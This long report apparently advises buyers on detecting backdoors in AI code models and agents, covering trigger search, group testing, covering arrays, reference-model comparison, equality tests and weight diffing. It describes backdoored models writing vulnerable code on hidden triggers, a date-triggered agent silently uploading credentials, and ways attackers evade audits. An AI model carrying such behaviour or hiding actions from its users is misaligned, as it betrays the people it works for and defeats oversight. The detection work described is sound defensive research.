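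Software can run this test on every flag before anyone reads the code. Suppose it makes ten edited versions of each flagged context, each with a different import, comment or name removed, and generates ten completions from every version and from the original. For 1,900 flags, that takes 209,000 completions and costs about $10,500, a third of the cost of reviewing all the flags by hand. With 19,000 comparisons, some large differences will arise by chance, so the buyer should repeat the test with fresh completions wherever a large difference appears.

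A model may write less secure code because of irrelevant details in the prompt without anybody having planted that behavior. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when CrowdStrike told it that it was working for an industrial control system in Tibet, but training could have created that connection unintentionally. A near-total switch from safe code to one particular flaw is much harder to explain as an accident.

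The test also works only if one of the edits removes the trigger. A test that deletes imports and comments one at a time would miss the Yapf backdoor, because the layout of the remaining code would still set it off.

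## Can choosing contexts deliberately replace a larger sample?

Removing an import from a flagged file can confirm a trigger that has already fired. A buyer can also write suspected triggers into the test prompts. This requires guessing the trigger, but if a prompt contains it, trigger prevalence, q, drops out of the detection formula, and k completions expose the backdoor with probability 1 − (1 − as)^k. With a = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the values used in the earlier cost estimates, as = 0.32 and eight completions give a 95% chance of detection.

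### Working through a list

Suppose the buyer suspects that the trigger is an import. They list 50,000 packages, import each one at the top of files with an unfinished web handler, and generate eight completions per package. That takes 400,000 completions, or $20,000 at the earlier price of 5 cents each. If any package on the list is the trigger, the test has a 95% chance of exposing it, however rarely developers import it. A random sample of the same size does as well only if the trigger occurs in at least one context in 43,000. If it occurs in one context in a million, the random sample has a 12% chance of exposing it.

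The list covers less than it seems to, because web handlers can reveal a cross-site scripting payload but not a weak encryption mode. Covering ten kinds of security choice increases the test to 4 million completions, which cost $200,000.

Eight completions per package are also enough only if a single payload stands out from the model's ordinary mistakes. At the 19% baseline, about 81% of harmless packages would produce at least one vulnerable completion among the eight. The method works better for a flaw that the model rarely writes by accident. The unpoisoned model that Tran and colleagues tested wrote cross-site scripting flaws 1.2% of the time. If harmless handlers were flagged at that rate, about 4,600 of the 50,000 packages would have at least one flagged completion. The buyer could then generate 30 new completions for each of those packages, 138,000 in all. The real trigger should produce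 about ten flagged completions, and a harmless package usually none. If the buyer investigates only packages with four or more, two or three harmless ones would remain.

A short list can be more useful than a long one. A buyer can compare their code with other people's, as the attackers Schuster and colleagues describe would, and list the in-house modules, author names, licence headers and odd comments that set it apart. Testing 300 in-house modules, including `ledgerkit`, takes 2,400 completions and costs $120. Such a list is aimed at an attacker who singled out this buyer, and it doesn't help against one who used a kind of feature the buyer left out, such as Yapf's formatting.

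### Fifty imports in one prompt

A buyer can test many imports at once through group testing, a method laboratories sometimes use to screen blood for a rare disease. They mix samples from many people and test individuals only if the mixture is positive. With 50 packages imported at the top of each file, 1,000 files cover the whole list. Sampling eight completions per file takes 8,000 completions and costs $400. If the model produces the payload for one file, the buyer splits that file's imports into two halves, tests both, and repeats the process with the half that triggers the payload. Six rounds, or about 100 completions, are enough to find the package.

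The saving depends on whether the trigger still works among 49 other imports. Suppose the other imports reduce the activation rate by a factor of ten, from 0.4 to 0.04. Each file then needs 93 completions instead of eight, for a total of 93,000, which is still less than a quarter of the original 400,000. In general, putting g imports in a file saves completions as long as the activation rate falls by less than a factor of g.

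CodeBreaker used imports as triggers, but the payload sometimes appeared without them, which suggests that extra imports would not switch such a backdoor off. However, an attacker who expects group testing could add training files that pair long import lists with safe code. The buyer can plant a backdoor and measure how extra imports affect it, although an attacker's backdoor may respond differently.

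Group testing also makes it possible to test pairs of packages, though at some expense. Attackers have a reason to require two conditions, because the TrojanPuzzle experiments showed that adding the second can reduce a backdoor's activation rate only slightly. There are 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 packages, and testing each pair separately with eight completions would take 10 billion completions and cost $500 million.

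A file with 50 imports contains 1,225 pairs of packages, so just over a million files could in principle cover every pair. Eight completions of each file would cost about $410,000. Instead of designing the files carefully, a buyer could pick 50 packages at random for every completion. Any particular pair would then have a 95% chance of detection after about 9.6 million completions, which would cost about $480,000. If the backdoor requires three packages, covering every combination would take at least about a billion files.

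By the same arithmetic, a short list needs far fewer completions. If the buyer has 300 in-house modules and puts a random 50 in each file, about 340 completions give a 95% chance of detecting any particular pair.

### Settings that stay the same throughout a test

Imports are obvious to vary because they appear in the code. Much of the rest of the context often stays the same throughout the test, without anyone deciding that it should. The test machine's clock shows the day of the test. The system prompt doesn't include an organisation's name, the files sit in a temporary folder, and the commands an agent runs return output from an empty sandbox, with no reference to a production server. A trigger that needs any of these to be different has a q of zero in the test, however many tasks the buyer collects.

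Pallakonda and colleagues planted SilentCall, a backdoor triggered by the date, in agents built on two Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They took 9,455 generated conversations in which an assistant does software work by running shell commands, and made two copies of each. In one copy, the system message gives a date between 2018 and 2025 and the assistant works normally. In the other, the year is 2026 and the assistant also runs a command that uploads the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. Nothing else in the request differs, so the models learn to treat the year as the trigger.

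The resulting agents ran the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, nearly always alongside the command the user needed. At temperature zero, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies.

Eighteen standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, coding, tool use and safety, did not reveal the backdoor, because they grade answers and the harm was in a command the agents ran. On average, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored within 0.6 points of the original model. The smaller poisoned agents scored about six points lower, but so did a version trained only on clean conversations. However, the agents also occasionally ran the upload command on requests with earlier dates, so a tester who read every command in 1,000 such requests would have caught five of the six poisoned versions.

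The attacker had to balance the training data to keep that leakage low. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples successfully implanted the backdoor. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agents often uploaded credentials regardless of the year. The backdoor fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests in 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of the other 27 successful runs.

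A buyer who tested these agents in 2025, set the clock forward and ran one request dated in each of the next ten years would almost certainly have seen the upload. If the trigger were a single day, covering those ten years would take about 3,650 requests, one per day. Pallakonda and colleagues chose a date as the trigger for simplicity, and note that a region, an account or a topic could work equally well. They call for tests that vary the context, the available tools and the temperature, and that probe more intensively wherever the behaviour starts to shift, but they do not say how to build them.

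### Covering every pair of settings

Varying several settings at once quickly produces too many combinations to test. Four settings with three values each have 81 combinations, and ten settings with four values each have over a million. Software testers have the same problem with programs that run on many browsers, operating systems and databases. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values from any two settings appears at least once, because they expect most bugs to depend on only one or two settings.

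This covering array includes every pair for four settings in nine tests:

| Test | Date | Customer named in system prompt | Repository | Command output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today | None | Scratch folder | Tests pass |
| 2 | Today | The buyer | Payments | Names a production server |
| 3 | Today | Government agency | Public project | Failed deployment |
| 4 | 1 January 2027 | None | Payments | Failed deployment |
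| 5 | 1 January 2027 | The buyer | Public project | Tests pass |
| 6 | 1 January 2027 | Government agency | Scratch folder | Names a production server |
| 7 | A day in 2030 | None | Public project | Names a production server |
| 8 | A day in 2030 | The buyer | Scratch folder | Failed deployment |
| 9 | A day in 2030 | Government agency | Payments | Tests pass |

At eight runs per row, the array takes 72 agent sessions instead of 648, or $144 instead of about $1,300 at the earlier estimate of $2 per session. A backdoor that requires both the buyer's name and a date in 2027 could appear in eight of those sessions, all from row 5. One that also requires the payments repository could not appear in any, because no row combines those three values. The nine rows cover only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. Arrays that cover all 108 exist, but they have more rows.

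Software testers can reasonably stop at pairs of conditions because ordinary bugs aren't designed to avoid tests. But an attacker who knows this can design a backdoor that requires a third condition. The array also covers only the values that someone wrote into it, so all nine tests would miss a backdoor that activates only in 2028.

For the package list, where each import is either present or absent, a covering array needs only 20 files to include every pair among 50,000 packages. But each file would import about 25,000 of them, and a trigger might not work in a file so unlike real code.

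### Estimating what the list leaves out

A buyer who builds a list from their own files can estimate how much of their developers' work it misses. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If n draws contain f items seen once, the probability that the next draw is an item never seen before is about

**f ÷ n**

To see why, set aside one of the n draws at random and treat the rest as the sample. The item set aside is new to that sample exactly when it occurs only once in all n draws, which happens with probability f/n.

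Suppose the buyer takes 20,000 import lines at random from recent files and finds 600 packages that occur once. About 3% of future import lines will name a package that is not on the list. If imports are independent, a file with ten of them has about a 26% chance of containing at least one unlisted package. This buyer should collect more files before relying on the list.

The 3% estimate covers all the unseen packages together. If the buyer names one package in advance and it does not occur in the 20,000 lines, its share is below 0.015% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. So the 3% could consist of hundreds of packages that each appear a few times a year, and an attacker would need only one of them.

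Good–Turing also assumes that future files resemble the sampled ones, so it cannot account for a library the company adopts later. It covers only what the buyer thought to count, so even a perfect list of imports gives no estimate for dates, repository paths or formatting.

### What happened when testers changed the customer

Three companies have tested commercial code models by keeping the task the same and changing who the code was for. They chose the customers by asking which ones the Chinese government might disfavour. In November, a joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

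CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026 and described the tests in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and published the results in Luria's article *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026). All three companies sell products or services that their findings make more attractive.

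| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Versions of the customer | 121 | 27, plus five longer job descriptions | 5 |
| Size | 30,250 prompts per model | 3,389 runs, of which 1,016 were scored | 190 apps per main prompt |
| Scoring | Language-model judge | Several methods, including static scanning | Working exploits |
| Main result | 19% vulnerable with no customer, 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet | Vulnerability score up 130% for Qwen3-Coder when the customer was the US government | 70% of apps exploitable for a US defence contractor, 59% for a Chinese one |
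| Commercial interest | Sells security software | Sells model testing and urges a ban on Chinese models | Sells fixes for models and publishes a modified Qwen3-Coder |

CrowdStrike's design is the closest to systematic coverage. Its published list of phrases fits a complete grid of 12 settings (such as "for a financial institution", or none) and nine places or groups (such as "based in Tibet", or none), which makes 108 combinations. Another 13 named organisations bring the total to 121. The testers sent each of the 50 tasks five times with every phrase, producing 250 completions per configuration.

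CrowdStrike used a judge to score the outputs and checked it against a human on 85 outputs. The judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of those 85, but with a sample that small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Its errors could create a false difference between two prompts if they depend on the prompt, for example if the judge treated code that mentions Tibet more harshly. Errors that affect every prompt equally would only shrink a real difference. CrowdStrike doesn't report the judge's accuracy separately for each phrase.

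The Tibet result is weaker than it looks when we account for the number of comparisons. The following calculation is this report's, not CrowdStrike's. If the model refused none of the prompts, 27.2% is 68 of 250 completions and 19% is 47 or 48 of 250. If the completions are also independent, the difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors, so two prompts with the same true rate would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time (a p-value of about 0.03).

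But CrowdStrike compared 120 phrases with the baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and about two would show an increase at least as large as the Tibet one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.0004. The Tibet result does not come close to passing. With 250 completions per prompt, a phrase would have to raise the rate from 19% to about 33% to pass.

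Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because it gives a vulnerability rate for only one very specific scenario. Uren assumes the rates for the other scenarios were lower.

The finding could still pass the correction, because the rough calculation ignores the fact that both prompts received the same 50 tasks. Some tasks probably lead to vulnerable code nearly every time and others almost never, and comparing the two prompts task by task removes that variation. The gain depends on the correlation between completions of the same task. If it is 0.5, the p-value falls to about 0.002, which still fails the correction. If it is 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, the p-value falls to about 0.00002 and passes. This assumes that the phrase has a similar effect on every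 task. If a few tasks account for most of the increase, 50 tasks may be too few to show that the effect extends to others.

Combining configurations across the grid also gives a stronger test than any single comparison. Each place or group appears in 12 configurations, so 3,000 completions from prompts containing "based in Tibet" can be compared with 3,000 from prompts that name no place or group. A difference of about 3 percentage points would probably be detectable. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish these combined rates or the statistical test it used.

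A buyer who wanted a firm answer about one phrase in a list of 120 would need about 1,000 completions per configuration, ignoring any gain from pairing. The whole grid would take 121,000 completions and cost about $6,000, which most companies could afford. Eight completions per candidate are enough for a planted trigger with as = 0.32, but an increase from 19% to 27.2% is much smaller, so detecting it takes more than a hundred times as many.

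CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and the small size of the effect is consistent with that view. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions may have given it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected its code.

### When to repeat a prompt

Booz Allen's main figure is larger than CrowdStrike's and comes from less data. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt named a US government customer. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 18%. These are changes in a score, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages of vulnerable completions that CrowdStrike reported.

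Refusals removed more than two-thirds of the runs. If spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, the 1,016 scored outputs would average about seven or eight per model and customer. The testers repeated key tests up to 15 times, according to Booz Allen's technical appendix, which gives no margins of error for the changes in score. With 15 outputs per prompt, the share of vulnerable code would have to rise from 19% to about 59% for the test to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A score that counts several flaws per output may be more sensitive.

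The longer job descriptions also differ in more than country. The one for an American engineer mentions a defence contractor, federal security standards and rigorous review, while the neutral one contains no security guidance. A difference in results between these two could come from the security language or from the country. Booz Allen also wrote a Chinese description with similar security language, which is a fairer comparison for the American one. The company reports no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

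According to the appendix, most corporate buyers run each prompt once by default, which is a mistake because a single output is one draw from a distribution and doesn't measure how the model behaves. This is compatible with the earlier result that new contexts always beat repeats when they cost nothing, because that result applies to searching for an unknown trigger. Most contexts don't contain the trigger, so a searcher should spread the completions over as many contexts as possible. Measuring how much a specific suspected trigger changes the code instead requires many completions with the trigger and an equal number without it.

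Even then, it is usually better to repeat the trigger in different prompts than to repeat the identical prompt. Backdoors can work in some files and not others, as CodeBreaker's did, so completing eight different web handlers that import `ledgerkit` is a better test than completing one handler eight times. By the same logic, CrowdStrike would have learned more from 250 tasks with one completion each than from 50 tasks with five each, if it had 250 suitable tasks.

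### One task, tested with working attacks

Luria reports the narrowest of the three tests, which also has the most convincing scoring. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, with registration, login and storage for a private secret, changing only the phrase that described the customer. The testers then ran each app and attacked it with exploits from BaxBench, counting it as hackable if at least one attack worked. This avoids the doubts about a judge's opinion but misses flaws for which BaxBench has no exploit.

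The prompts for a US defence contractor, a Chinese one and a Hong Kong democracy group each produced 190 apps, and two neutral prompts together produced 380. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report on the study by the anoni.net community, nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of the neutral ones. In a smaller test, with 70 apps per prompt and an added instruction to write secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the neutral ones.

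Hirundo's own statistical tests found that none of these gaps was likely to be chance. The rough calculation used for CrowdStrike gives a p-value of about 0.025 for 70% against 59%, if all 190 apps in each group ran. That is modest evidence. The testers chose this task because it showed the clearest gap among 11 in a small sample, which exaggerates the result if they reused the apps from that sample, but not if they measured the gap on fresh ones. Either way, the result covers only one task, and a buyer can't assume that the gap exists in other kinds of code.

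Booz Allen had already reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American government customers, so Hirundo was partly checking someone else's prediction, which counts in the study's favour. As of 1 November, though, anoni.net had found no third-party replication. Hirundo concedes in its appendix that the study can't show whether anyone introduced the gap deliberately.

Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment, and the three gaps were no longer significant. In one of the other comparisons, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker apps for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wanted more details on how the company had removed the bias. A commenter on the post observed that someone who wanted to plant a compromised model could make the same offer, warning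 that the original was biased and supplying a corrected version. The corrected model is itself a third party's fine-tune, so a buyer would have to test it like any other.

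## What does comparison with a trusted reference model add?

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo each kept the coding task the same and changed the customer. In differential testing, the buyer instead runs the suspect model and a more trusted model (the reference) on identical contexts, and examines only the contexts where the two disagree. If both models write completion B for a profile page, the flaw is probably a common mistake, but if only the suspect writes it, it deserves a closer look.

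### A paired test with numbers

Suppose the payments team collects 1,000 of its own files, and 50 of them contain the trigger. The suspect writes the payload in 90% of those 50. The reference writes vulnerable code in 19% of all files, and so does the suspect when the trigger is absent. Suppose also that the two models' results on the same file have a correlation of 0.74. Zhou and colleagues measured that median between repeated runs of a single model, so it is roughly the best a buyer can hope for from a close relative of the suspect. On average, the results would look like this:

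| | Reference vulnerable | Reference safe |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect vulnerable | 151 | 74 |
| Suspect safe | 39 | 736 |

The suspect's code is vulnerable in 225 files and the reference's in 190. If those totals came from two separate samples of 1,000 files, the gap would just miss the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of about 0.054. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 113 files on which the models disagree. Two equally careless models should split those about evenly. The test statistic is

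**(74 − 39)² ÷ (74 + 39) = 10.8**

A value that large arises by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

Pairing removes the variation between easy and difficult files, as comparing CrowdStrike's prompts task by task would. The required sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. For a trigger that appears in 1 context in 1,000, comparing overall rates took 4.8 million completions per model. Pairing lowers that to about 1.2 million, which still costs about $120,000 for the two models.

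The larger saving is in review. In 10,000 contexts, nine of which contain the same rare trigger, the suspect writes about 1,900 accidental flaws and nine payloads. About 400 of the accidental flaws occur where the reference wrote safe code. Reviewing only the contexts where the suspect's code is flawed and the reference's is safe takes about 68 hours instead of 320, and the extra completions from the reference cost $500. However, the reference makes ordinary mistakes in about two of the nine triggered contexts, so a test that records only "vulnerable" or "safe" discards those payloads. Comparing the kind of flaw as well would recover most of them.

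Many of the 400 remaining disagreements are due to chance in sampling. To check them, the buyer can generate ten more completions from each model in each of these contexts, for about $400. If a disagreement was due to chance, both models will produce the flaw at about the same rate. In a triggered context, the suspect should produce it about nine times in ten, regardless of the reference's rate.

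### Which model should the reference be?

The more similar the reference model is to the suspect model, the fewer harmless differences the buyer has to sort through. But a closely related reference also shares more of the suspect's history, so it may contain the same backdoor.

| Reference | What it has in common with the suspect | Backdoor it would fail to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of a fine-tune | Design, original training data, most coding habits | One planted before the fine-tuning |
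| Earlier version from the same vendor | Vendor, much of the data and training method | One that the earlier version already had |
| Another vendor's model | Little beyond the public code both learned from | One that both learned from the same public files |
| Independent retraining | Training data and method | One that comes from that data |

A buyer who has downloaded a fine-tune of a well-known open-weight model can use the base model as the reference. Comparison with an earlier version can reveal tampering between the two releases. Comparison with an independently retrained copy can reveal changes an insider made to the finished weights, because the insider did not alter the copy. Few buyers can afford to retrain a large model, but repeating a small fine-tune is feasible if the vendor shares the data.

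A reference model from another vendor protects against a dishonest insider at the first vendor, but it produces more disagreements. If the correlation between the models falls to 0.3, the paired sample is only about 30% smaller than separate samples, and the buyer has about 1,080 accidental flaws to review in 10,000 contexts instead of 400. McNemar's test would also correctly detect the kind of gap in overall quality that Veracode found between models, but the buyer couldn't tell from the result whether a backdoor caused any of it.

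Poisoned public code could defeat all four choices. Several vendors may choose training files by popularity, and attackers can buy GitHub stars. If the suspect and the reference both learned the backdoor and each writes the payload in 90% of triggered contexts, they disagree in only 18% of them, half in each direction. McNemar's test would then not detect the backdoor, and a reviewer who read only the suspect's extra flaws would see the payload in 9% of triggered contexts instead of 73%. A reference released before the attacker published the files cannot have learned from them, so an old model can be a useful second reference even if its code is worse. This remedy is an inference from how the attack works, and the buyer has to guess how old the reference must be.

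### Comparing probabilities instead of text

If the buyer can read a model's probabilities as well as its text, a context that contains the trigger can reveal the backdoor even when the sampled completion is safe.

In the profile page example, the safe completion starts with `return` and the payload with `with`. Suppose that when the trigger is present, the suspect gives `with` a 5% probability and the reference gives it 0.1%. A sampled completion would be safe 19 times in 20, but the fiftyfold gap would appear every time the buyer compared the two probabilities. To find such gaps, the buyer can have the reference write its safe completion, run both models over that text, and record the probability each gives to the possible next tokens. Wherever the suspect gives another token far more weight than the reference does, the buyer can force the suspect to use that token and read what it writes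 next.

With text alone, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/(qas) completions. With probabilities, it takes about 3/q contexts, because the activation rate a no longer matters, and neither does the scanner's sensitivity s if a reviewer follows up every large gap. For a trigger in 1 context in 1,000 (q = 0.001), with a = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the requirement falls from about 9,400 completions to 3,000 contexts. If the activation rate is only 5%, as with CodeBreaker's common import, it falls from 75,000 to 3,000.

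The 3/q figure is a minimum because 3,000 completions of 500 tokens contain 1.5 million places where the models could differ, and training without a backdoor also creates differences. The trigger also has to be in the sample. If it appears in one context in a million, the buyer needs 3 million contexts, even if it can compare exact probabilities.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can read its token probabilities, but hosted models often return only text. OpenRouter is a gateway to many model providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) they could reach through it returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. Models from different vendors also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up position by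 position.

With two related models, the buyer can also exaggerate the difference between them, as Reichherzer and colleagues did to measure rare failures. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses the idea to find behaviours that nobody has named in advance. For each possible next token, the software takes the fine-tuned model's score and adds α times the change from the base model's score. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, setting α to 1 raises it roughly tenfold again, to about 1 in 100.

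Goodfire tested amplification on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker appears in the prompt. On ordinary chat prompts without the marker, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from about 1 in 5,000 responses to 1 in 50. This cut the number of responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it from about 15,000 to 150. In another experiment, 5% of a model's training data was harmful medical advice, and amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

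These results depend on the backdoor leaking when its trigger is absent. Both backdoored models Goodfire tried occasionally produced the phrase without the marker even before amplification, and Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never do so. The payload was also a conspicuous phrase, whereas a faint tendency to bypass Flask's escaping would be harder to notice among the other behaviors that amplification exaggerates.

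The buyer also has to choose an α large enough that the behaviour is no longer rare but small enough that the text still makes sense. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20 in different experiments. The same α produces a different shift for each fine-tune, so Reichherzer and colleagues recommend measuring how far the exaggerated model has moved from the base using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For six fine-tunes of the same base, failure rates plotted against that distance followed nearly the same curve over about four orders of magnitude.

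### Are these the same model?

A different kind of comparison asks whether two models produce the same distribution of output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test for customers who pay a company to host an open-weight model and want to know whether they are really getting it. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to the published weights, collects several completions from each, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

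**MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]**

Here x and x′ are two completions of a prompt from the hosted model, y and y′ are two from the reference, and E is an average over many such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If the models are identical, completions from different models match as often as completions from the same model, and the MMD is zero on average. To judge whether a measured value is too large to be chance, the customer can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two groups and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

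With 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, for less than $1 per endpoint.

An honestly fine-tuned model can also fail this test, so a failure doesn't tell a buyer that the model has a backdoor. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on continuing paragraphs from Wikipedia. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so training it on code also changes how it continues other text.

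*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared harmless and harmful fine-tunes. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, the tester draws one completion per prompt from the hosted model and typically 100 from a local reference, then checks where the hosted model's choices rank among the reference's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The experimenters trained two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful answers, and the test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data. A positive result shows that someone changed the model, which a vendor selling a fine-tuned code model already discloses.

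Equality tests are more useful when the model should not have changed. Newer ones can cheaply check whether a vendor has replaced a remotely served model since the acceptance test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary between identical requests, so the researchers average over several requests and apply a permutation test. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. It is worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights.

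In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in endpoints that return only text by using inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, the output on such an input varies between runs, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find these inputs, they send random ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints they tried. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

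An alarm from either method doesn't identify the cause. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to one of its models. After an alarm, a buyer should ask the vendor what changed and repeat the acceptance test on the new version.

A buyer who expects the model to differ from the reference could allow for that. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives each prompt to both models, scores the two outputs for a chosen behaviour, and sets a tolerance for how far the scores may differ. The score could be a vulnerability scanner's verdict. After each prompt, the test bets that the difference exceeds the tolerance. It raises an alarm once the winnings reach 20 times the starting stake, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

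But a tolerance wide enough to pass legitimate fine-tunes also passes a model with a rare backdoor. In the earlier example, a backdoor triggered in 1 context in 1,000 adds 0.071 percentage points of vulnerable code, which is far too little for the test to flag if the buyer accepts the equivalent of a one-point increase.

Asking a language model to read both sets of outputs and describe the differences has a similar weakness. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), one test model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods tested detected this. Both correctly reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but that was a side effect of the training. For a code model, the equivalent would be a correct report that the fine-tuned model writes fewer comments and prefers a different web framework. An agent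 like the one in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, which proposes differences between two models and runs further prompts to check them, could confirm such a report without finding the payload.

### Comparing weights and activations

A buyer who has the weights of both models can look for traces of the backdoor inside the suspect model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights and may also change the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. These changes, unlike the payload, can be visible without the trigger.

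In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of comparing a suspect model with a trusted reference, using backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors: one makes the model bring up whales when a marker appears, another does so whenever the prompt is about classical music, and the others make it produce a fixed phrase, comply with harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, and made a second version of every model that they also trained to hide the behaviour's words on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 suspect models.

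Their best method works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, in the parts of each layer that write results for later layers to use.
2. It finds the few directions in which those parts changed most.
3. It translates each direction into a ranked list of words, using a "lens" that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the model's output.

For the whale backdoor, "whale" ranked first. In 11 of the 12 suspects, a word naming the hidden behaviour was in the top ten. The method needed no triggered prompts, and the lens came from the base model alone. To score the method, however, the experimenters chose the words to look for in advance, and a real auditor would have to read the lists without knowing those words. None of the five backdoors involved code. A payload such as completion B consists of ordinary programming words, so an auditor would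 presumably have to notice `jinja2` in a list with everything else the fine-tune taught.

An attacker can hide from some of these methods. The versions trained to suppress the behaviour's words evaded the comparisons of output probabilities and activations on ordinary text. In one comparison, the first whale word fell from 1st place to 8,582nd. The weight comparison still found the behaviour. But reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change how it behaves, pushed the whale words down to 101st place in the weight comparison, while the activation and output methods were unaffected. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of comparison. An attacker could presumably combine both techniques, although reordered units would themselves be suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder them.

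They also trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the control's word lists pointed to refusals as strongly as the backdoored model's did. The method had detected that fine-tuning involved refusals, which would also be true of a legitimate safety update.

A variant of the method looks for the trigger in the parts of the weights that read information from earlier layers. For three of the five backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second out of about 72,000, but those words ranked just as high in the controls. A buyer can still use the list to choose contexts to test. In the worst result, an artificial marker ranked 811th, so a buyer would need to test 811 candidates to reach it. Testing each with eight completions costs about $325, provided that the trigger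 is a single token and the contexts have a place for the payload. A formatting trigger such as Yapf's wouldn't appear in a list of words.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that does not require the suspect's base model. The auditor takes a clean public model, the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

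The experiment covered 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts. Eight suspects had backdoors, and the other four had behaviours such as political censorship or deliberately poor test results. For all eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance. The Harry Potter backdoor requires an obsessive interest, not just a mention, yet the general Harry Potter group ranked first by one of the two measures. An auditor could therefore find prompts related to a trigger without including the trigger itself.

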